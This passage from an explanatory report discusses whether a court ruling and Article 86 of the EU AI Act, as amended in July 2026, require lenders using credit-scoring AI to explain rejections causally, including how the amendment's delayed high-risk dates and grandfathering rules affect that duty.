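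The figures of 15, 25 and 50 in the applicant's letter are information of this kind. They are causal claims about the program only. The ruling doesn't require the lender to compare groups or explain why they live in different districts, so the dashed arrow shows more than the Court required.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone and rely on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, though some listed systems are exempt. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that the list includes systems that assess creditworthiness. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, the company using the system must provide the explanation, even if a human makes the final decision.

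Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept that general date, including for Article 86. But under the amendment, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system, and so no duty to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the amendment did not postpone.

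The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that one lawfully marketed unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same.

Neither the ruling nor Article 86 requires a causal account of a gap between groups. The "main elements" of the applicant's rejection would presumably include her district, but not the reasons her group more often lives in districts like it. The July amendment makes causal analysis easier because it lets companies process sensitive data, such as race, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. But as Cuatrecasas points out, it doesn't require them to look for bias. A lender could therefore give every rejected applicant a lawful explanation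 without calculating how much of the gap between groups arises through district.
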